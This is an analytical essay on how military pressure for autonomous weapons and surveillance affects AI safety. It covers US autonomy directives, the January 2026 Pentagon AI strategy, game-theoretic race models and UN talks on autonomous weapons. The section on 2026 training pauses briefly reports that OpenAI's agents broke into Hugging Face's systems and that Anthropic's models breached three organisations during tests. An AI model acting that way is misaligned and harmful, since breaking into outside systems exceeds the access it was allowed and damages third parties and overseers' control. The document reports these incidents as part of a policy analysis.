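# How military and state pressure for autonomous weapons and surveillance affects the safety of AI development

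## What is being asked, and why armed forces want autonomous weapons quickly

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Navies and air-defence units have used simple versions for decades, mostly against incoming missiles. Artificial intelligence (AI) has enabled such weapons to recognise more things and work in more places. Related techniques let police forces and intelligence agencies search the faces, movements and messages of large populations. Several governments want more of these weapons and surveillance tools soon.

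AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm. It includes testing, limits on use and research on whether people can control the systems they build. Much of it concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend; misalignment is the lack of it. Critics of military AI often argue that state demand makes AI less safe. That argument combines two different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

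The first claim is that state money and pressure draw researchers towards targeting, tracking and surveillance, and lead companies to drop limits they would otherwise build in. The second is that the threat of war, or of a rival developing the technology first, leads developers to test less and users to trust their machines more than they should. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a defence ministry might move hundreds of engineers into targeting software and still test that software for years, while a company with no military customers might cut corners because it fears another company.

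Both claims assume the same chain of causes. It begins when a government wants a capability. The government gains leverage over developers when it can reward or punish them through contracts, research grants or threats. Two American instruments matter most here. An "all lawful uses" clause is a contract term that lets a government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the company's own policy says. A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding that excludes a supplier's products from defence systems and contracts. Developers respond by deciding what to build, how long to test it and which requests to train a model to refuse. Those decisions change how often AI systems cause unintended harm.

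None of these steps is inevitable. A developer can refuse the money, or accept it without interfering with its safety team. Military demand can also make development safer. Armed forces have a stronger reason than most customers to pay for reliability, because their soldiers have to be near these machines.

Accidents are rare, often secret and hard to trace to a cause, so most of the usable evidence concerns four factors that come before them and that outsiders can at least try to measure. The first is the share of effort spent on safety, as seen in staff, money and computing power. The second is testing before release, which armed forces call test and evaluation, where they check that a system works and fails safely before they field it. The third is the limits built into models, as seen in usage policies and refusals. The fourth is openness about failures, as seen in whether developers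 and armed forces publish their accidents or conceal them. Redirection should mainly affect the share of effort and the limits, while carelessness should mainly affect testing and openness.

The debate also often involves the safety–performance trade-off and automation bias. The safety–performance trade-off is the assumption that work on safety reduces speed or capability. If it is false, a rushed developer has no reason to skimp on safety. Automation bias is carelessness among users, who tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

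### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The standard definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War; under either name, it is commonly known as the Pentagon.) Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after a person has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version had "human operator" instead, but the change makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person.

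Existing weapons fall along a scale of autonomy, with remote control at one end. For example, a crew on the ground flies the American MQ-9 Reaper drone over a satellite link, finds the target on a screen and fires the missile.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier locks the seeker onto a tank, fires, and takes cover while the missile steers itself. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, described an attack as a "kill chain", a sequence of steps from detection to the strike. Under the directive, software may find, track and rank possible targets, point them out, time the shot and guide the weapon in, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as a person decides what to hit.

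Operator-supervised weapons, which come next on the scale, can select and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. The Phalanx gun on warships works this way in its automatic mode, detecting and firing at incoming missiles, and it already counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Weapons at the far end of the scale operate without anyone watching. Israel's Harpy, a drone with a warhead, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives on the source without anyone approving that particular target.

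Academic writers prefer the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack before it happens, while a human on the loop can only interrupt an attack. In July 2026 Just Security, a law and policy journal, roughly matched "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how specifically the operator selects the target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as a particular model of tank. So a drone is semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against a column he has seen, but the same drone, running the same software, is autonomous when he sends it into a valley to hit any tank of that model. Inspecting the drone can't settle which it is. An armed force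 can therefore buy large numbers of semi-autonomous weapons and make them autonomous later by changing the orders or updating the software.

The directive does not cover, among other things, cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A program that only recommends targets to an officer probably counts as a non-weapon, although it can influence who gets attacked as much as a missile seeker does. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, most plausibly enter the kill chain through such programs.

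The directive permits autonomous weapons and does not require a human in the loop. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", plus senior approval for most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Its idea of safety also differs from a civilian one. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the drafters added that it does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. An AI company can make a chatbot safer by having it refuse more often, but a weapon that refuses to fire at the right moment has also failed.

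### Why remove the operator

Armed forces give several reasons for taking the person out, and the reasons do not all call for the same amount of autonomy.

A remotely piloted drone needs a steady radio link, which the defender has every incentive to jam. Jamming tends to be worst in the last few hundred metres, close to the defender's transmitters, where a low-flying drone may also drop out of its pilot's line of sight. A cheap remedy is software that tracks a target the pilot has already chosen and flies the final stretch alone. A drone with this software is still a semi-autonomous weapon. But if the link fails before the pilot has chosen a target, only a drone that can pick its own remains useful. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets after losing communications.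 The matching paragraph of the 2023 version has no such rule, and a weapon with a mode for selecting new targets after losing communications now counts as autonomous and goes through the approval process.

People also react slowly. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second comes over a warship's horizon at roughly 25 kilometres, so the crew has about 80 seconds to detect, identify and shoot it. At three times that speed they have less than half a minute, and several missiles may arrive together. This is the oldest argument for autonomy, and the least disputed because the weapon is defensive and its targets are objects. In April 2026 the Joint Staff extended the argument to attack in a revised targeting doctrine, which it approved but did not publish. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the doctrine's forecast that the speed of future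 war, together with rivals' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The drafters described current practice as human in the loop, envisaged a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and acknowledged "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That reply is compatible with the forecast because the official was describing current practice.

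The number of pilots also limits how many drones an army can use. If each drone needs its own pilot, an army with a thousand trained pilots can fly at most a thousand drones at once, however many its factories make. It can exceed that limit only if one person can direct ten drones, or a hundred, and a person directing a hundred is no longer choosing targets in any real sense. Of the reasons armed forces want autonomy, this one pushes hardest towards full autonomy, and it follows directly from wanting drones in large numbers.

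Cost connects the other reasons for wanting autonomy. Planners care about the cost per target destroyed, which is the price of a drone divided by the chance that it hits. In an invented example, a $1,000 drone that gets through jamming one time in five costs $5,000 per hit. Adding a $300 guidance module that raises the chance to one in two lowers the cost to $2,600. In Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed to Iran's use of "$100,000 drones destroying multi-million dollar radars". He added that a drone can hold a position in place of a soldier. This is important to commanders, but a remotely controlled drone can do it too.

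Keeping weapons cheap works against safety because it limits testing. A navy can spend years testing a ship's gun that it will keep for decades, but a manufacturer that must deliver a drone for $1,000 and revise it every few weeks has little money or time for such testing.

### The American programme

The United States publishes more about its plans than most countries do, and its plans grew very fast between 2023 and 2026. They start with Replicator, a 2023 Pentagon initiative to field thousands of "attritable" drones, meaning drones cheap enough to lose. The Pentagon requested $500 million for it for fiscal year 2025. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* gives Replicator a much larger goal, hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones by 2028, but Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the smaller number at the launch.

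The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) has since absorbed Replicator. It received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

Part of that 237-fold rise is an accounting effect. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request gathers "all unmanned efforts" under one heading, including training and maintenance, and that the group could take up to five years to spend the money. The total request for drones and for defences against them is a better guide to growth. *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) put that total at more than $74 billion, triple the previous year's level, which is still an extraordinary one-year rise for a defence budget.

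The DAWG money was only a request, however, and Congress might not approve it. According to The Cipher Brief, it was part of a package that the administration hoped to pass by budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported that in June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, indicated that the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to keep its drones if the $350 billion package failed. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was still urging Congress to pass the package on 30 September, according to Yeni Safak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. Drones also have support in Congress outside that bill. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations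 Bill, 2027*, senators recommended spending $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request on a list of priorities that includes drones, and complained of relying on "one-time infusions of cash".

The Pentagon's organisation changed along with its funding. Williams's *Under new management* (2026) reports that at the start of July 2026 Hegseth ordered a single portfolio office for unmanned systems, which took over supervision of DAWG. On 30 September he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer, the highest rank in normal use. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes his reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He wanted both expensive, sophisticated weapons and cheap ones in bulk, and cited Ukraine as proof that designs must change as quickly as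 the battlefield does. Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that each armed service will set up its own component of the command.

A one-year effort called Project Agincourt is doing the preparatory work. It is led by Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs energy trader who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Operators, engineers and companies are to work in short development cycles, and the Pentagon plans to use realistic exercises and, "when possible", combat to decide which systems to expand rapidly. Combat is the most realistic test, but it is also the one in which a failure is most likely to kill somebody.

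West and Strasiser set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command in a memo of 30 November 2026, which Vincent obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They are to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, and the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can begin work, by 1 October 2027. They defined its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange".

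The command does not yet exist in law. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it on his own authority if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that the Senate must confirm its commander and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence policy bill includes a similar body, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing, so the same organisation would both promote the weapons and judge whether they work. Meanwhile, the services are already moving ahead. On 1 October the acting Army secretary ordered faster fielding, by fiscal year 2028, of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, among others.

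### China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel

China's government published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its policy of military-civil fusion aims to make civilian and military research support each other. Its 2019 defence white paper presented "intelligent" warfare as the future of war. At United Nations talks in 2018, Chinese diplomats backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and they defined such weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify. China publishes no budget line comparable to DAWG's, so American officials who speak of a race are estimating how fast China is moving from parades, procurement notices and intelligence. These estimates could be too high or too low.

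Russia's best-known system is the Lancet, a small drone with a warhead that Russian forces have used widely in Ukraine. Its maker advertises automatic target recognition, but it is unclear how often Russian units let the software choose targets. In December 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced plans for a separate unmanned systems branch of the armed forces. Russian diplomats have consistently opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

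Ukraine wants autonomous weapons out of need. It was short of conventional armour and aircraft, so it turned to cheap drones. According to one estimate in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), these drones have caused about 70% of Russian casualties. Ukraine made unmanned forces a separate branch of its military in 2024, and a state body called Brave1 has channelled grants to drone makers since 2023. Much of the autonomy in Ukrainian drones is modest. If jamming cuts the link to the pilot, a module on the drone completes the attack on a target the pilot has already picked.

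Israel has built and exported the Harpy, a fully autonomous weapon, since the 1990s, long before deep learning. Recently it has mostly sought software that finds and tracks targets for human officers. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that American technology companies supplied some of the technology for this during the wars in Gaza and Lebanon. The directive's definition would not cover such software if a person gives the final order.

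### The January 2026 strategy

The clearest statement of the wish for speed is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it, he called military AI a race and ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He issued two other memos the same day and followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

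The strategy centers on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of using AI in combat, Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant deals with deterrence. The remaining two are office tools, including GenAI.mil, which gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. Each project had six months to show its users a first result.

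Four of the memo's instructions bear directly on safety. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and the department will make this a primary criterion for purchases. That leaves the government at most a month after release to test a model. Hegseth also gave a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" the authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo describes the barriers to be eliminated as "blockers to" a list of things that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean obstacles that slow testing down, or testing itself as an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09, but it is department policy, not statute, so the memo's wording does not exempt it from a waiver.

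Hegseth's third instruction was to measure deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions. He wrote that usage and effect should decide most future funding. The unclassified text shows programme managers the consequences of being slow, but it does not require a count of errors or accidents, sets no penalty for mistakes, and does not contain the word "safety".

Finally, he required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language, also called the "all lawful uses" clause, to every contract for AI services. That demand was the central issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

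In the Department of War memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". People who work on AI safety have read this as an admission that the Pentagon will field AI systems that may not do what their users intend. The memo does not define "alignment", and "imperfect alignment" could also mean that not every office has agreed yet, as it can in large organisations. Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth used "aligned" and "aligns" for fit with policy, as in "aligned with America's AI Action Plan". The sentence appears under the heading "Speed Wins", between remarks on learning speed and an order to measure deployment velocity, and nothing nearby discusses how models behave. But the memo is about AI models, and by 2026 "alignment" was the established word for whether they do as people intend, which a strategist drafting on this subject would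 probably have known.

The text slightly favours the bureaucratic reading, and the sentence doesn't prove that the Pentagon accepts misaligned AI. Whatever Hegseth meant by the word, the 30-day deadline, the power to waive requirements and the choice of metrics all push towards fielding systems with less checking.

The department has a serious argument for all this. Rivals are adopting the same technology, and commercial models improve so quickly that a force which spends two years approving one will fight with an obsolete model. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." Hegseth added in the memo that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If so, delay carries its own safety risk, because the older model is less reliable. He also expected the department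 to learn by using the models, with operators reporting faults within days and developers correcting them before the enemy could adapt. Software companies work this way, and they find faults that no laboratory test would have revealed.

The argument's main weakness is that it is too general. Hegseth applied one rule to all seven projects, but whether delay is worse than error depends on what the system does and whether the country is at war. A faulty chatbot in a supply office wastes an afternoon, while a faulty agent at the end of a kill chain may hit a bus, which no software update can undo. Ukraine is losing soldiers every day and can estimate the harm from a month's delay. The United States can only guess, because it is preparing for a war with China that may never happen.

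Later orders weigh risk more carefully. In a memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones, Hegseth told commanders to consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, officials may grant interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and delivering equipment counts as a success only if people can use it lawfully and safely. In Congress, both chambers' drafts of the 2026 defence policy bill similarly paired the adoption of commercial AI with governance frameworks and teams to oversee and assess models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the Pentagon's university.

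The White House has asked for both speed and control. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Donald Trump told the national security agencies to remove barriers to AI and to rely only on AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* notes that he gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the press has reported no new version.

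## How rivalry can make spending less on safety the rational choice

The Pentagon justifies haste by pointing to rivals, and Chinese planners can reason the same way about the United States. Each side may then give up safety that both would have preferred to keep, even if neither is reckless. Game theorists have worked out when this happens.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They designed it for a race to build the first very powerful AI, but wrote that it also fits other technologies in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

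Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change during the race. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, because no other team gets to turn on an AI.

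A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower can accept defeat, which has an expected payoff of s(1 − e), or overtake by reducing its own safety to just below s − D, which has an expected payoff of almost s − D. Overtaking is better for the follower if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. As in the paper's formula, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most D/e without being overtaken, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

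With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can be sure of winning only if it keeps its safety level at or below 0.2, and at 0.2 the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster at that level falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win. When enmity is 1, the leader knows that it will probably cause a disaster. But if it raised its safety level to 0.3, the follower would overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.1, and everyone would be worse off.

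Doubling the lead has the same effect in this formula as halving the enmity. Governments usually try to widen the lead through bigger budgets or export controls on chips. A rival that sees those measures as hostile may fear defeat more, which raises enmity and cancels some of the gain.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In their model, each team's capability is a random value between 0 and some maximum, and a higher maximum makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking. For two teams with enmity of 1 and a maximum of 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster if the teams don't know even their own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows its rival is close behind can work out exactly how much safety it must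 give up to stay ahead, while a team that knows neither capability would improve its odds only slightly by giving up safety. When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, disaster can be less likely if each team knows both capabilities than if it knows only its own.

More teams usually mean more danger. In the same example, the risk rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut back on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

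### Luck, laggards and safer technology

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins, but research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through a number they called decisiveness, m. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)). A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

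They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety spending raises a state's chance of winning by more. They also softened the earlier warning about information. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less intensely, or that they are close and spend less on safety. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

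Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and not very decisive when researchers must search widely for anything that works. A cheap drone that gets a better guidance module every few weeks is an iteration. By that reasoning, the drone competition is more decisive, and so more dangerous, than a search for an unknown breakthrough in AI, and publishing more about each side's drones might not ease the competition.

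The same model covers races in which the loser can also cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. When two armies compete over drones, both usually field them, so this version probably describes them better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

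*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. It found that the behaviour of a state that is behind depends on how hostile it is to its rival. A moderately hostile state tends to hold back until it catches up, but a very hostile one that is not far behind is willing to gamble on using the technology early. If the very hostile state catches up, the shared risk falls. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a narrower gap always makes the leader less safe.

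Their other main result suggests that research alone may not make military AI safe, because safety improvements can increase the total risk. In an invented example, an army can use a cautious version of a drone with a 1% chance of disaster or a more capable version with a 10% chance, and it chooses the cautious one. Engineers then halve the risk of the capable version. The army decides that 5% is tolerable and switches, which raises the actual risk from 1% to 5%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Once a technology is safe enough, however, further improvements always reduce the total risk. This point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will accept more risk to use the capable version.

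Simulation games offer some evidence of how people behave in a race, which may differ from how teams behave in a mathematical model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran over four years. Players act as governments and AI companies, choosing what to develop and how to treat one another, and facilitators decide the consequences. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players repeatedly made international agreements, which the simplest race models leave out, but those agreements often came under strain.

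These games are weak evidence about how dangerous a race would be, because the designers wrote that danger into the rules. The findings also come from facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison of games with and without rivalry. The games are more useful as evidence that people who see the danger of a race try to negotiate but find it hard to keep a bargain.

### When an unreliable weapon loses battles

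All these models assume a trade-off between safety and performance. Many soldiers would reject that assumption and see safety as part of performance. A drone that loses its target, attacks its own side or is taken over by a hacker is a bad weapon, and an army that buys thousands of them may lose to one that tested its drones properly.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include this possibility, but their model can be extended to cover it. Suppose that each unit of safety still reduces speed by one unit but returns a fraction r of that unit as better performance. The follower must now sacrifice more safety to overtake, and the highest safety level the leader can sustain rises from D/e to D/((1 − r)e). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, that level is 0.2 in the original model, 0.4 when r is 0.5, and 1 (complete safety) when r is 0.8. When r reaches 1, precautions no longer slow a team down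 overall, so the race gives no one a reason to skimp on them.

So the size of r matters more than whether a race exists, and r varies by type of harm. It is high for failures that armies notice quickly and suffer from themselves, such as missed targets and attacks on their own troops. Rivalry can increase spending on preventing these failures.

An army gains much less from spending on safety when strangers bear the harm. If a drone mistakes a farmer's tractor for a gun carrier and kills him, the army loses only the drone. Armies still have reasons to avoid such mistakes, including the laws of war, the opinion of allies and the risk of making new enemies. These reasons are stronger in some countries than in others, and they weaken when a country fears losing a war.

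Rare catastrophic faults are even harder to detect. If a fault appears once in 10,000 missions, an army that flies 1,000 test missions has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Stafford and colleagues give the example of an AI adviser that wrongly concludes that an enemy attack is imminent and recommends striking first. It might give good advice for years before making that mistake, and that record would give officers more reason to trust it. The army that fielded it would also suffer only part of the harm from the resulting war.

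Some dangers increase with reliability. A cyberweapon that works every time is more useful to whoever steals it, and a surveillance system that never misidentifies anyone is a better tool for persecution. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that designing a weapon for maximum advantage may reduce some shared risks, but that reducing others still conflicts with that advantage.

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for CNAS, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argued that technological superiority is not the same as security, because complex new systems bring accidents, unforeseen interactions and opportunities for sabotage. One country's accident can harm others, as it would if a virus escaped from a laboratory. Danzig expected armed forces to keep pursuing superiority, but he wanted them to plan for the accidents it could cause, with their opponents where possible.

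The military's need for reliable weapons does promote safety, but time pressure also limits this effect. A unit that may lose its position tonight can't wait two years for an excellent weapon, and may sensibly use a drone that works half the time. The effect is strongest in peacetime, when an army can wait for a better weapon, but officials then can't learn from battle which weapons fail.

### Whether "race" is the right word

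In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at CNAS, questioned whether military competition in AI is an arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast in response to each other. Scharre pointed out that AI took less than 1% of the US defence budget, and that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. But he worried that even without an arms race, countries that fear falling behind might field systems before testing them enough.

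Scharre's point about low spending has weakened since he wrote. The American fiscal 2027 request for drones and for defences against them is triple the previous year's and makes up about 5% of the whole defence request. Not all of that money would pay for AI, but the growth is abnormal. However, an arms race also needs a second participant that responds, and outsiders can only estimate what China spends, so Scharre's doubt about the label "arms race" remains reasonable.

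Officials now speak freely of a race. The heads of the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said in a joint statement in August 2026 that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. President Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as an example of American race talk, but judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the United States could provoke the race it fears by acting as though one were already under way.

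The 2013 model depends mainly on an assumption that Trump's slogan shares, which is that one side wins and the contest ends. That might be true of superintelligence, but it is not true of drones. Russia and Ukraine each adapt to the other's drones, and neither army wins the war by being first with a new module. When the contest continues, a side that fields a bad weapon suffers the consequences, so it has more reason to be careful than the model implies. But it is also tempted to cut corners again with every new version.

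### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily slowed some of their AI work despite competing fiercely. During a security evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's two-week pause in the reinforcement-learning training (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. AP reported that the company would resume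 only when confident in additional safeguards.

The slowdowns are compatible with the race model, even though each company gave time to its rival. Under the 2013 formula, a leader can trade some of its lead for safety, and a company that is months ahead can spare two weeks. OpenAI's August pause was also short and partial, and the company began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The two companies had similar accidents at about the same time, so neither was slowing down alone.

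The better explanation is probably that safety had become part of performance. An agent that attacks outsiders exposes its maker to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and a company can't sell an agent it can't contain in a test environment. In terms of the extended model, r rose sharply once the failures were public and linked to the companies by name. Because the pauses came after the accidents, they are good evidence that rivals will pay for safety when a failure is visible and expensive to them, but not that they will pay to prevent a failure nobody has yet seen.

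President Trump drew a different conclusion from the same events, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", AP reported. His position fits the race model better than the companies' behaviour does. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers in one country and are subject to the same courts. The American and Chinese governments have no authority above them, and each sees the other's victory as far more dangerous than either company sees its rival's. High enmity makes a leader believe it must accept less safety, and a government can believe this even when the engineers who work on the technology want to slow down.

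None of these pauses involved a weapon. A defence ministry may not disclose an accident, and it has no customers to lose, so the pressures that worked on the two companies would affect it less.

### Agreements that could change the payoffs

An agreement can help by making it rational for rivals to be careful again. It might reduce enmity, for instance by giving the loser a share of the benefits. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs. The bargain can enforce itself because each side loses something by leaving it. But when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only for some sizes of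 gap between the rivals.

An agreement might also ban the most dangerous choices for everyone, so that nobody loses ground by giving them up. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have this aim. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 it agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

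Some of those elements concern safety directly. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants at a consultation the following January noted that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later said that the final version includes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and that these are based on a requirement that its users can understand its anticipated effects.

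He was speaking at a preparatory meeting in September, which UN speech-recognition software transcribed as part of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The same transcript shows that the consensus settled little. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how people should control its weapons. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had changed fundamental parts of the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. In another session, Turkey's delegate said the wording on human judgement set no new legal standard, according to the United Nations.

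The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules. Their proposal had wide support. The UN General Assembly had earlier urged the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and in October 2026 its disarmament committee approved a further resolution calling for a negotiated instrument, with 163 states in favour. But the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts may recommend whether it should be binding.

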